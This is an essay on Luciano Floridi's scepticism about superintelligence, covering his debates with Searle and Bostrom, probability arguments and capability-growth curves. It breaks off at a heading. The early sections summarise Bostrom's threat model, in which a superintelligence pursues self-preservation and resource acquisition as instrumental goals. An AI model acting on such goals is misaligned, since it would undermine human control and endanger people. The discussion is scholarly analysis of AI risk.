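# Luciano Floridi on superintelligence risk, 2014 to 2026

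## Who Luciano Floridi is and what The Fourth Revolution claims

Luciano Floridi is an Italian philosopher of information. He studies what information is and what happens to people and societies once machines record and process so much of it. Many readers outside philosophy know him for arguing, since the mid-2010s, that machines smarter than people are logically possible but so implausible that worrying about them is an irresponsible distraction.

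In 2011 Floridi was at the University of Hertfordshire. By the time his best-known book, The Fourth Revolution, came out in 2014, he was Professor of Philosophy and Ethics of Information at Oxford and a senior research fellow at the Oxford Internet Institute, according to the author's note on AbeBooks. He moved to Yale in 2023 as founding director of its Digital Ethics Center, and he has also held a chair at the University of Bologna. He has worked on policy as well. In 2012 he chaired the European Commission's "Onlife" group, on how digital technology was changing European society. The New Atlantis introduced him in 2017 as chair of the Data Ethics Group at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science. From 2018 he sat on the Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, which wrote the ethics guidelines for "trustworthy AI" that the Commission published in 2019.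 He has spent years working on rules for ordinary AI, so his dismissal of superintelligence does not come from indifference to AI.

### The idea Floridi rejects

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the idea its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined such a machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Most writers now call this superintelligence. Good argued that because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine would be better at it than people are. It could design a machine better than itself, that machine could design a better one again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided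 it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Later writers, above all the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, used the word "singularity" for the turning point at which superintelligence appears.

Nick Bostrom, who was then also a philosopher at Oxford, gave the idea its fullest treatment in *Superintelligence* (2014). Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, identifies two theses as central to the case for danger. According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a machine as clever as Einstein could have counting blades of grass as its only goal. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, very different final goals call for the same intermediate steps, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources. Together they imply that a superintelligence could be catastrophic without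 any malice. Bostrom also tried to estimate how fast an intelligence explosion might go, treating the growth of a system's intelligence as the effort put into improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it. Once the machine can supply much of that effort itself, growth may become sudden. He thought human-level machines had a fairly sizeable chance of arriving by the middle of the century, but he did not claim that any of this was close.

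Three famous men brought the worry to the public. Elon Musk tweeted in 2014 that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. That December, Stephen Hawking said that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race", and in January 2015 Bill Gates told Reddit users that he was concerned too. Floridi was still quoting Hawking and Gates in *Ultraintelligent Machines* (2022). Musk also gave $10 million for AI safety research, of which $1.5 million went towards a centre under Bostrom. Brundage complained that the many newspaper rebuttals tended to point at the limits of existing AI. Those limits don't answer Bostrom's claim that the problem is hard enough to start working on decades ahead.

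### The fourth revolution, the infosphere and enveloping

*The Fourth Revolution* came out in the same year and from the same publisher as Bostrom's book, but it is about how information technology changes the way people understand themselves and the world. Floridi divides human development into three ages. In prehistory, people kept no records. In history, they record and transmit information, but other technologies, especially energy technologies, matter more. Some societies have now entered what he calls hyperhistory, in which they could not function without machines that process information.

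The title refers to a series of blows to human self-importance. Freud listed the first three in 1917 and counted his own work as the third. Copernicus showed that humans are not at the centre of the universe, Darwin showed that they are not separate from and above the animals, and Freud showed that they are far from fully understanding their own minds. Floridi adds a fourth blow from Alan Turing, the mathematician who laid the foundations of computing. After Turing, humans are no longer alone at the centre of the world of information, because machines process information too, and often better. Floridi calls people "inforgs", or informational organisms.

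He had worked this out well before 2014, though his wording changed a little. In 2008, in *Artificial intelligence's new frontier*, he described inforgs as "not so dramatically different from clever, engineered artefacts". By 2014 he was describing the artefacts as "no cleverer than a toaster" and human intelligence as unique. The two statements are compatible if he meant, as he seems to have, that humans resemble artefacts in handling information but differ from them in understanding it. But someone who read only the first might well think he saw little difference between minds and machines.

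Inforgs and machines share what Floridi calls the infosphere, a word he modelled on "biosphere". In a talk in Rome in November 2013, printed as *Present and Foreseeable Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2015), he defined it as the whole informational environment, made up of everything that carries or handles information, with its properties, interactions and relations. It is wider than cyberspace because it also includes offline and analogue information.

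In the same talk, Floridi explains why machines succeed, which is the part of his thinking most relevant to superintelligence. He argued that AI has always had two aims. It has been "astoundingly successful" as engineering, which tries to reproduce the results of intelligent behaviour, but "a dismal disappointment" as a branch of cognitive science, which tries to produce intelligence itself. Floridi says the engineering could succeed without real intelligence because people changed the world. For a long time, it had seemed that a machine would need some real intelligence, or at least the capacity to learn and adapt, to cope with a messy and changing world.

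He calls this enveloping. In robotics, an envelope is the three-dimensional space a robot can reach. A dishwasher, for example, is a closed box with racks, hot water and a timer, in which a very simple mechanism is enough to wash the dishes. The person who loads it does whatever calls for judgement. Manufacturers build this instead of a robot that stands at the sink and washes up as a person does, which would have to recognise a greasy pan, pick up a wine glass without breaking it and notice when a plate was clean. Floridi remarks that ironing remains a chore because nobody has found the right envelope for it.

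Floridi claims that envelopes, meaning environments adapted to suit machines, were once confined to appliances and factories but have spread through ordinary life as people fill the world with sensors, tags, satellites and data. He says driverless cars get around more easily because their surroundings have come to suit them, not because of a breakthrough in machine intelligence. He explains automatic translation in the same way, arguing that with enough data, enough people online and good statistical tools, a program can produce a usable translation without understanding the text.

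This explains past success well, but it does not show that a machine could never manage outside its envelope. In 2013 Floridi based that stronger claim on the state of the art, arguing that nobody had much idea how to get beyond the intelligence of a toaster.

Floridi took the danger of enveloping more seriously than any robot uprising. He compared humanity and its machines to a married couple. The machine is the spouse who does more and more of the housework but is stubborn and cannot change, while humanity is clever, adaptable and increasingly lazy. The marriage works because humanity does all the adapting. In the same way, people might end up building houses with round walls and high-legged furniture to suit a robot vacuum cleaner. Floridi wanted designers to foresee such adaptations and knowingly choose or refuse them.

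### What the book says about thinking machines

Two chapters of *The Fourth Revolution* deal with intelligence and agency. In them, according to the Citizen's Income Trust's review, Floridi argues that people are adapting the world to computers as they are, with some choice in how they do it, and that computers are not becoming more intelligent. He discusses the singularity in the preface, which also opens the Arabic edition, *الثورة الرابعة* (2017). He groups it with posthumanism and "cyberculture" as one of several fashionable attempts to make sense of life in hyperhistory. He finds these ideas suggestive even where they don't convince him, and adds a Brazilian saying to the effect that the hole goes deeper.

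Floridi's remarks on superintelligence in *The Fourth Revolution* (2014) are mild compared with what he wrote later. In *Children of the Fourth Revolution* (2011), published before Bostrom's book and Hawking's warning, he had already written that enveloping has nothing to do with "some sci-fi singularity" and had called talk of a "super AI" taking over in the near future unrealistic. He thought much of the singularity debate came from confusing AI's two aims, which led people to treat each engineering success as a step towards a mind.

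### The dispute with John Searle

In October 2014 *The New York Review of Books* published "What Your Computer Can't Know", John Searle's joint review of Floridi's and Bostrom's books. Searle, who taught at Berkeley, was a leading philosopher of mind. He died in September 2025, and Quillette's *Do Androids Dream?* (2025) marked his death with an essay on his ideas. He is best known in this field for the Chinese Room thought experiment. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook that tells him which Chinese characters to hand out in reply to the ones that come in. His answers may satisfy every Chinese speaker outside, but he still doesn't understand Chinese. Searle held that a computer running a program is in the same position, and so "no program by itself is sufficient for thinking", as quoted in MIT Open Learning Library's *Searle, Minds, Brains and Programs*.

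From this, Searle drew an objection to each book. Against Bostrom, he wrote that superintelligent computers are no real danger because they have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency", a line quoted in Hibbard's *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"* (2014). Against Floridi, he distinguished things that exist whatever anyone thinks of them, such as mountains and molecules, from things that exist only because people treat them as such, such as money and marriage. *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (The Hedgehog Review, 2014) explains that Searle put the information in books and computers in the second group. He argued that this information would not exist without conscious minds, so it cannot be what the world is made of.

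Floridi called the review "astonishingly shallow and misguided". In his reply, *Luciano Floridi responds to NYROB review of The Fourth Revolution* (2014), he credits the fourth revolution to Turing, not himself, and says the smart technologies in the book are ordinary artefacts, not "some unrealistic AI, as the review would have me suggest". He thinks the pressing question is how much their surroundings allow digital systems to do, not whether they can think or know, "for they cannot". He also denies claiming that the world in itself consists of information. He says that, like Kant, he does not know what the world in itself is like, only that people now conceive of it in terms of information. He argues against Searle's distinction on the grounds that some things are relational, including information such as a train timetable. Food is another example, because whether something counts as food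 depends on both the stuff and the animal that eats it, though sand is never food.

In his reply, which The New York Review of Books printed beneath the letter, Searle quoted the book's sentence "what is real is informational and what is informational is real" and asked whether Floridi now wished to deny it. He argued that if Floridi meant only that our concepts of the world carry information, the claim was trivial, since all concepts do. Searle also found nothing in Turing about inforgs or an infosphere. This was a fair point, since Turing's work may have caused the revolution, but he did not describe it in Floridi's terms. The book is more guarded about metaphysics than Searle allowed, because the sentence he quoted describes the widest sense of "infosphere" and depends on our first interpreting reality in informational terms.

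The rejoinder does not mention thinking machines. The claim that Searle had criticised Floridi "for being a believer in true AI", meaning machines that really think and understand as they do in films, comes from Floridi himself, in his spring 2015 article *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L*. If Searle did read him that way, the mistake was easy to make. A short BBC animation about the fourth revolution, which Floridi otherwise recommends, contains the same mistake, changing "better at accomplishing tasks" to "better at thinking". Floridi answers that a dishwasher cleans plates better than many people do, but nobody supposes that it thinks better.

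The article places the quarrel within a wider debate between two camps. Floridi calls the first camp "Singularitarians", who expect superintelligence and fear it. He calls the second "AItheists", who hold that computers only shuffle symbols, so true AI cannot exist and AI raises no problem worth discussing. He counts Searle among the AItheists. Floridi says he agrees with much of Searle's view, and the two hold nearly the same position on whether present machines understand anything. But he argues that a machine with no mind can still beat people at chess, predict what they will buy and reshape their work, and that a philosopher who sees only an "electric typewriter" will miss these effects. He disagrees with the Singularitarians because he thinks true AI is "utterly implausible", though not logically impossible.

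The label fits Searle loosely. Searle denied that a program alone could think, but he allowed that people might one day build a machine that duplicates the brain's causal powers, including consciousness. He also found it easy to imagine someone programming robots to kill. Floridi's middle position is thus closer to Searle's than his division of the debate suggests, and the two differ mostly in what each thought worth a philosopher's time. PhilVideos' *A Discussion of Artificial Intelligence with John Searle and Luciano Floridi* documents the October 2016 conference where the two men discussed AI on a panel. At the conference, Searle told the Norwegian paper Ny Tid that he gave talks to Google employees and told them they were "talking nonsense".

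### Floridi's texts on superintelligence and AI, by date

- **2014:** *The Fourth Revolution*, and the letter in reply to Searle.
- **2015:** *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L*, on the two camps.
- **2016:** *Should We Be Afraid of AI?*, an essay in the magazine *Aeon* that takes the same case to general readers.
- **2020:** *GPT-3: Its Nature, Scope, Limits, and Consequences*, with Massimo Chiriatti, on an early large language model (an AI system that learns from vast amounts of text to produce text).
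- **2022:** *Ultraintelligent Machines*, an essay that returns to Good's intelligence explosion.
- **2023:** *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, on ChatGPT and similar systems.
- **2024:** *Why the AI Hype Is Another Tech Bubble*, on the money flowing into AI.
- **2025:** A second paper under the title *AI as Agency without Intelligence*, on AI as a new form of agency.
- **2026:** Interviews.

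## Why Floridi calls superintelligence possible but implausible

Between spring 2015 and May 2016, Floridi made the same argument to three audiences. He first wrote for philosophers, in the paper on Singularitarians and AItheists that also included his dispute with Searle. In January 2016 he published a short version in the *Financial Times*, *Humans have nothing to fear from intelligent machines* (2016). On 9 May he published a longer version in *Aeon*, *Should we be afraid of AI?* (2016). The *Aeon* essay repeats much of the paper word for word but changes some phrases.

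### Three dogmas and a concession

Floridi says Singularitarians hold three "dogmas": that some form of superintelligence is likely to appear in the foreseeable future, that humanity runs a major risk of being dominated by it, and that people alive now have a primary duty to make sure it either never appears or turns out benign. He adds that they keep the date vague, preferring futures close enough to worry about but too distant for anyone to prove them wrong.

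Despite his dismissive tone, Floridi agrees that a superintelligence would be dangerous. If one appeared, he writes, "we would be in deep trouble", and in the *Financial Times* he says that Hawking is right about what full AI could do. He is unmoved because the arrival of the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse would mean even deeper trouble, and nobody plans for that. He doesn't argue that a superintelligence would be friendly or that people could simply switch it off, so his dismissal depends almost entirely on his claim that one is unlikely.

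"Likely" is also a stronger word than a worried person needs. People insure their houses against fire without thinking a fire is likely.

### Mere logical possibility

Floridi says that Singularitarians, when pressed, retreat to saying that superintelligence could develop. He agrees that it could, but only in the sense that the idea contains no contradiction. He distinguishes this from a real prospect, such as being sick tomorrow when you already feel unwell, and compares it to the possibility that you are a butterfly dreaming that it is human. It is also logically possible that a relative you have never heard of just died and left you $10 million, but Floridi sees no reason to take that possibility seriously.

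This is logically right, because bare possibilities are endless and many of them would call for opposite precautions. But Bostrom relied on a sizeable chance of human-level machines by mid-century, not on a bare possibility. In *Unknown Future, Repeated Present*, a close reading of the two philosophers, Simeone (2022) writes that logical possibility is enough for Bostrom. That reading concedes too much to Floridi. Simeone also quotes Bostrom's better answer, that refusing to state probabilities does not reduce the uncertainty and "would just hide it from view".

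The probability matters so much because the stakes are large. A rough measure of the risk is expected deaths, the number of people who would die multiplied by the chance that it happens. With 8 billion people alive, a 1% chance that superintelligence kills everyone comes to 80 million expected deaths, roughly the toll of the Second World War. A one-in-a-billion chance comes to 8. Anyone who believes the lower probability can agree with Floridi that dirty water deserves attention instead.

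The philosopher Huw Price turned this into a rule for public debate. In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), he argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less probable it must be before anyone may safely ignore it. He suggests the record of commercial aviation, about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit for an acceptable risk to the species. Even at that limit, the expected number of deaths among 8 billion people would be 800. Price was criticising a 2023 editorial in *Nature*, but his rule also applies to Floridi.

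Floridi never states a probability, and his butterfly comparison only loosely implies one. Specialists at the time gave much higher figures. *Now it's time to prepare for the Machinocene*, which Aeon published in 2016, as it did Floridi's essay, reported that most of them thought human-like machine intelligence more likely than not within the century. In a survey of machine-learning researchers cited in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), the median respondent gave a 5% chance that human-level AI could lead to outcomes such as human extinction.

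Floridi distrusts such forecasts and recalls two that failed. Bill Gates said in 2004 that spam would be solved in two years, and Robert Metcalfe, a co-inventor of Ethernet, predicted the internet's collapse in 1996. These failures are a fair reason to doubt the 5%, but they are an equally good reason to doubt anyone who is sure that the true figure is close to zero.

A persuasive argument does not justify a tiny number by itself, because the argument may be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked this out with safety reports on particle colliders as their test case. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument against it is sound. Then:

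P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the report is seriously flawed. Suppose also that if it is flawed, the chance of the catastrophe is one in a thousand. The chance that the report is flawed and the catastrophe happens is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's own estimate, and expected deaths rise from 8 to about 8,000.

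Ord and colleagues had physics calculations in mind, and Floridi's argument is much less formal. A reader might think it 90% likely to be sound and allow a 10% chance of catastrophe if it is not. That brings the reader's estimate of the risk back to 1%. These numbers are invented, and a sceptic could choose lower ones, but reaching one in a billion would take extraordinary confidence in a philosophical argument about engineering.

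Floridi answered some objections in his 2022 restatement, *Ultraintelligent Machines, Singularity, and Other Sci-fi Distractions about AI*. To people who say it is better to be safe than sorry, he replies that they should also carry a wooden stake in case they meet a vampire. He also recalls a colleague who argued that true AI deserves to be taken seriously because flying once seemed impossible too. Floridi replied that the same reasoning would show that people may become immortal. He is right that past surprises don't make any particular surprise likely. But the colleague could have made the weaker claim that people who rule things out are sometimes wrong, which is all that "better safe than sorry" requires. The vampire comparison also overlooks the billions that industry is spending to build AI, since no industry is making a similar effort to create vampires.

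The serious worry behind the joke is that if any tiny probability counts once the stakes are high enough, someone who invents a big enough disaster can talk a person into anything. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging. Price accepts the point in general but thinks it is irrelevant to AI, where the probabilities people claim are far from tiny. Danaher (2015) gives Floridi some support with a different argument. In *Why AI doomsayers are like sceptical theists and why it matters*, he compares Bostrom's defence of AI risk to a move that some believers make in arguments about the existence of God, and he calls for clearer standards on what a claim of possibility can prove.

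### Not knowing how to build a mind

Floridi's main reason for his low estimate is that "we have no idea how we might begin to engineer" true AI, as he writes in the *Aeon* essay, not least because people understand so little about their own brains. In the *Financial Times*, he denies that existing smart technologies lead towards true AI. He suggests that building them is like climbing a tree in the hope of reaching the moon, because at the top there is nowhere further to go.

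His evidence there was thin. He cited a conversation from the Loebner Prize, an annual contest for chatbots. A judge said that a car could not fit into a parking space because "it was too small", and asked which was too small. The winning program replied that it was not a walking encyclopaedia. The Next Web's *Just because robots can't enslave us today doesn't mean A.I. will be* (2016), an angry reply to the column, accused him of drawing a general conclusion from one answer. It also pointed out that the exchange came from the 2014 contest, not the 2015 one, and that the program had scored 107 out of 120 for relevance, correctness and clarity. The Next Web's argument relied heavily on Moore's law, but it was right that a machine's failure today doesn't show what later machines will do.

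A bigger difficulty is that people often build things before they understand them. Farmers bred heavier animals for thousands of years before anyone knew what a gene was, and natural selection produced human intelligence with no understanding at all. Floridi himself discusses AlphaZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind that learned to play better than any person by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. He compares it to a pair of knives that sharpen each other. AlphaZero's engineers had to understand the training method but not the winning strategies, which the program found through training. A similar process might produce general ability without anyone first understanding how intelligence works.

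Floridi would reply that AlphaZero plays well without thinking, just as a dishwasher washes well without thinking. This defends his claim about true AI, meaning a machine that understands. It is a weaker reply to Good's ultraintelligent machine, because Good defined that machine by what it could do. Floridi tries to address this gap with his later thesis of agency without intelligence.

Copying the brain is also only one route to general AI. Rapaport (2023) makes this point in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* against two other sceptics, Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, who held that nobody can model the brain well enough for general AI to succeed. Rapaport answers that they have shown at most that this is impossible in practice with present mathematics, and have not ruled out other kinds of theory.

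In the *Aeon* essay, Floridi adds an argument from the limits of computation. All existing computers are versions of the Turing machine, an abstract model of what a computer can do, and mathematicians have proved that some yes-or-no problems have no algorithm that always answers them correctly. One such problem is deciding whether any given program will eventually stop. But nobody has shown that people can solve these problems either, and a limit that applies to both humans and machines would not prevent machines from matching or surpassing humans. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose has argued that human minds escape the limit, but Floridi does not take up that argument.

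### Growth that levels off

Floridi says that singularitarians who run out of other arguments turn to mathematics, usually Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. He objects that Moore's law is about computing power, not intelligence. As an example, he says his robot vacuum cleaner may clean better each year but will never use his credit card to book itself a holiday.

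He also objects that fast growth may stop, and borrows a joke from *The Economist*. The average turkey weighed 13.2 pounds in 1929 and over 30 pounds by 2014. If the trend continued, turkeys would be as big as people in 150 years and bigger than the planet within 6,000. Real growth often follows an S-shaped curve instead, which mathematicians call logistic:

f(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here L is the ceiling, k sets the speed of growth, and t₀ is the midpoint, when the curve reaches half its ceiling and its growth begins to slow. Long before the midpoint, the exponential term in the denominator is so large that the 1 beside it hardly matters, and the formula reduces to roughly L × e^(k(t − t₀)), which is ordinary exponential growth. The early curve determines only a combination of L and t₀, so a low ceiling with an early midpoint looks the same as a high ceiling with a late one.

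A made-up example shows how little the early data reveal. Each quantity below starts at about 1 and at first doubles every period.

| Periods elapsed | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,024 | Ceiling of 1,048,576 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 7.9 | 8.0 |
| 5 | 32 | 31.0 | 32.0 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 512 | 1,023 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1,023 | 524,288 |

After five periods the two curves with ceilings differ by about 3%, a difference that error in any real measurement would hide. If human ability were 10,000 on this scale, only one curve would ever reach it, and it would pass it easily. If human ability were 100, both would pass it.

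Floridi is therefore right that exponential growth proves nothing about the distant future. But his argument also requires the ceiling for machines to be below human ability, and the S-curve doesn't show that. The turkey joke works because everybody already knows that birds can't grow to the size of planets, but nobody has comparable knowledge about the limits of machines. Aeon gives a reason to suspect that their ceiling is higher than ours, since a human brain has to fit through the birth canal and runs on about 20 watts of power.

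Researchers have since had the same argument over real data. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, measures an AI system's "time horizon", which is how long humans take to do the software tasks that the system completes half the time. It found that this horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a logistic curve to METR's figures for 15 leading models and put the midpoint at 6 June 2025. Their curve fitted the existing points better than METR's exponential did, but they conceded that data alone cannot rule out either.

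A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its midpoint, so their fit implied that the horizon would never get much beyond twice its June 2025 level. If it doubled every seven months, it would pass that limit in well under a year. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed a series running to Claude Mythos in May 2026 and did not dispute its exponential growth. But they warned that equal multiples on the scale don't mean equal progress, because going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The early ceiling looks wrong, though a higher one may still exist.

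### Distraction from real evils

Floridi used to find Singularitarians merely funny, like people in tinfoil hats. He changed his mind partly because famous people had joined them and partly because he came to see the fear as "irresponsibly distracting", a worry for rich societies that forget famine, poverty, terrorism and environmental disaster. In 2022 he added UNICEF and World Health Organization figures showing that 2.2 billion people lacked safely managed drinking water and 4.2 billion lacked safely managed sanitation.

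The objection that superintelligence distracts from real problems is partly a moral claim about priorities and partly a factual claim about attention. The moral claim again depends on the probability of disaster. If that probability were 1%, superintelligence would be a real problem, and working on it would not be a distraction.

The factual part can be tested, at least for AI's own harms. Hoes and Gilardi ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people in 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Each treatment group read five headlines with short lead texts on one topic, either AI as a threat to human existence, its immediate harms, or its benefits. A control group read none. Participants then rated what AI could cause and, in the later experiments, how likely various outcomes were and how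 much they would matter.

The doomsday headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses, which worried people more throughout. One result in the second study did support Floridi's view. People who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. The larger third study found no such drop.

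These experiments count against the idea that one fear simply drives out another. But they measured opinions just after people had read a few headlines, while Floridi's complaint also covers what governments fund, what newspapers print and how clever people spend their careers. The main results do not show whether fear of AI takes attention from famine or disease.

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) examined a more institutional version of the distraction argument, in which talk of extinction feeds hype and investment and lets technology executives set the agenda. They found no evidence that the talk had caused the investment. ChatGPT could explain both the investment and the fear, and more money could fund work on present harms as well as future ones. Their argument weakens the claim that distraction is inevitable, but measuring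 how much distraction occurs would require a study of budgets and legislation.

### What changed between 2015 and 2022

*Ultraintelligent Machines* keeps the structure of the earlier texts and many of their jokes. The changes are small but not all in the same direction.

| Subject | 2015 paper | 2016 *Aeon* essay | 2022 restatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Singularitarian view | "ludicrously implausible" | "implausible" | "implausible" |
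| Concern about superintelligence | "laughable" | not worth losing sleep over | not worth losing any sleep over |
| True AI | "utterly implausible" | "utterly implausible" | "utterly implausible" |
| Superintelligence, in the opening dogma | "likely" | "likely" | "likely or at least not impossible" |
| A mind emerging from a Turing machine | no direct prediction | will not happen | "Nobody seems able to explain how" |

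Floridi may have chosen the milder adjectives in 2016 because he was writing for a general magazine. Large language models cannot be the reason, since GPT-3 came out four years later. He did not change his most important judgement, "utterly implausible".

Floridi later softened his claim about Turing machines. In 2016 he stated that no conscious, intelligent entity was going to emerge from one. By 2022 he said only that nobody seemed able to explain how this might happen, so somebody might still explain it later.

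Other changes make Floridi's case harsher. The dogma now covers anyone who thinks superintelligence "at least not impossible", which includes people who merely refuse to rule it out. Taken literally, it also includes Floridi, who insists in the same essay that true AI is logically possible. He also calls it "immoral" to speculate about Hollywood scenarios while billions lack clean water.

Floridi adds an analogy from Bertrand Russell, who imagined a china teapot orbiting the sun, too small for any telescope to detect. Nobody would have to take the teapot seriously just because it couldn't be disproved. Floridi calls belief in the singularity "teapotism" and hardens his stance that believers must produce the evidence. This also commits him to changing his mind if computer science gives some reason to expect superintelligence. Price would put the burden on skeptics, because wrongly ignoring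 a catastrophe does far more harm than wrongly preparing for one. The comparison is also odd because companies are deliberately trying to build superintelligence.

The biggest change is in the time frame Floridi gives. In 2015 he usually spoke of the foreseeable future. In 2022 he criticised experts who "timidly hide behind a 'not yet'" and gave his own answer as "not now, not never", evidently meaning not ever. He compared true AI to a calculation that would take longer than the life of the universe, which is logically possible but will not happen. We can work out how long such a calculation would take by counting its steps, but Floridi gives no comparable estimate for true AI. He points only to the fact that nobody knows how to begin, and he qualifies even "never" with "to the best of our knowledge".

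His argument also relies heavily on the word "never." He writes that if a real Terminator were merely not yet possible, and would not be for a long time, "we should panic. Immediately." Most people who worry about superintelligence believe it is not yet possible, but they ask for much less than panic.

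## Agency without intelligence and what it implies for risk

Good's ultraintelligent machine only has to outperform people, so Floridi's denial that machines think does not rule it out. Floridi responds that AI is a new kind of agency, which completes tasks successfully without intelligence. He was already writing about this separation of agency from intelligence in 2017, and in 2020 he applied the idea to a large language model.

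### The GPT-3 tests

OpenAI gave researchers access to GPT-3 in June 2020. Floridi and Chiriatti, in *GPT-3*, begin their discussion of it with a lawn. Alice and a robot mower, Ambrogio, can leave exactly the same cut grass, so nobody can tell from the lawn which of them mowed it. (Floridi owns an Ambrogio.)

Floridi and Chiriatti borrow the terms "reversible" and "irreversible" from computing to describe whether an answer shows what kind of source produced it. A NOT gate is reversible because it turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so you can always work out its input from its output. An exclusive-or gate is irreversible because it outputs 1 whenever its two inputs differ, so a 1 could have come from 0 and 1 or from 1 and 0. Similarly, the answer to "2 + 2 = ?" or "do you like ice cream?" is irreversible because you can't tell from it whether a person or a machine answered, even if the answer is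 wrong. They call the answer to a question like "how many feet can you fit in a shoe?" reversible because the question takes some grasp of meaning and context, so the answer may show whether it came from a person or a machine.

The distinction is really one of degree, and a ratio makes this clearer:

R = P(answer | person) / P(answer | machine)

Suppose 95% of people and 5% of machines answer the shoe question sensibly. R is then 19, so a sensible answer multiplies by 19 the odds that a person wrote it. If machines improve until 95% of them answer sensibly too, R falls to 1 and the question no longer helps.

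Floridi once judged a Turing test, in which interrogators put written questions to hidden people and machines and try to tell them apart. One contestant was the chatbot Eugene Goostman. Floridi saw people waste their questions. A BBC journalist, for example, asked "do you believe in God?", which a machine could have answered adequately by choosing yes or no at random.

Floridi and Chiriatti tested GPT-3 on mathematics, meaning and ethics. It correctly answered 6 to "solve for x: x + 4 = 10", but gave 50000 instead of 60000 for "x + 40000 = 100000". When asked "tell me how many feet fit in a shoe?", it produced irrelevant bits of language. It made remarks they called unacceptable when asked what it thought about black people, and in further trials it regularly endorsed stereotypes.

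Floridi and Chiriatti concluded that seeing GPT-3 as the start of general AI was "merely uninformed science fiction", and that it was as intelligent as "an old typewriter". Five years earlier, Floridi had criticised AItheists for seeing only an electric typewriter. The two remarks are compatible because the earlier one was about AI's effects and the later one was about GPT-3's intelligence. The GPT-3 article also predicts the biggest change in writing since the word processor.

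The tests support this verdict less than they seem to. Floridi and Chiriatti themselves say that a wrong answer in mathematics doesn't reveal whether a person or a machine gave it. The racist remarks don't distinguish machines from people either, as they admit when they joke that GPT-3 passed the "racist Turing Test". That leaves the shoe question, which they put to one early model. *Imitating Imitation*, a reply to them, also notes that performance was still rising steadily with model size, so much larger models would probably follow.

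But Floridi and Chiriatti's argument did not depend entirely on the tests. They treated passing the Turing test as necessary but not sufficient for intelligence. They also expected that machines might one day answer questions about meaning as well as people do, and they were already intrigued by how GPT-3 continued a Dante sonnet from its first four lines. They cared about how a machine gets its result, and for that they relied on what they knew of GPT-3's design, in which the model continues a text with whatever fits it statistically.

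### ChatGPT and the argument from form

In March 2023, just over three months after ChatGPT's release, Floridi generalised the idea in *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*. Texts consist of words, words of letters, letters of zeros and ones, and zeros and ones of electrical or magnetic states. AI now handles those states so well that the resulting text often looks as if a person wrote it. Because AI works only on the form of the text and never on its meaning, Floridi concludes that language models "do not think, reason or understand" but do statistically what people do by understanding.

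Floridi illustrated agency without intelligence in Public Seminar in 2025. A person and an AI system sit on opposite sides of a transparent screen and assemble a million-piece jigsaw of Raphael's *School of Athens*. The person sees sky, buildings and books, while the machine sees only the white backs of the pieces and fits them together by shape, over millions of steps. Anyone watching from the front would be convinced that the machine knew what it was building.

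The weak point in Floridi's argument is the step from "works on form" to "does not understand". A neuron responds to electrical and chemical signals, and no single neuron understands a sentence, yet people do. If understanding can arise from parts that lack it, listing a machine's parts doesn't show that the machine lacks understanding. Floridi says that neuroscience has only begun to explore how people handle meaning, so it is hard to see how he can be sure that the way language models work has nothing to do with it.

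Floridi cites failures of AI systems to support his argument that they have agency without intelligence. Google's chatbot Bard gave incorrect information in a public demonstration, and the company lost over $100 billion in stock value. Language models invented references, got simple sums and crochet patterns wrong, and missed trivial inferences. He asked ChatGPT for the name of Laura's mother's only daughter. The answer is Laura, but ChatGPT replied that it had no access to personal information about families.

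The philosopher Eilenberger (2023) also tried trick questions on ChatGPT, such as what time it was on the sun, and found that it held up surprisingly well. Floridi expected the Laura error to disappear, and compared such mistakes to holes in software that engineers close once they are found. The failures therefore illustrate his thesis but do little to support it.

Floridi is more generous to language models than some critics. He thinks the phrase "stochastic parrots" is only partly right, because the models recombine what they learned in new ways rather than merely repeating it. He adds that real parrots have an intelligence that AI lacks. He prefers to compare ChatGPT to a lazy student who takes a little from each of a dozen sources and hands in a coherent essay without having understood much.

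### What counts as an agent

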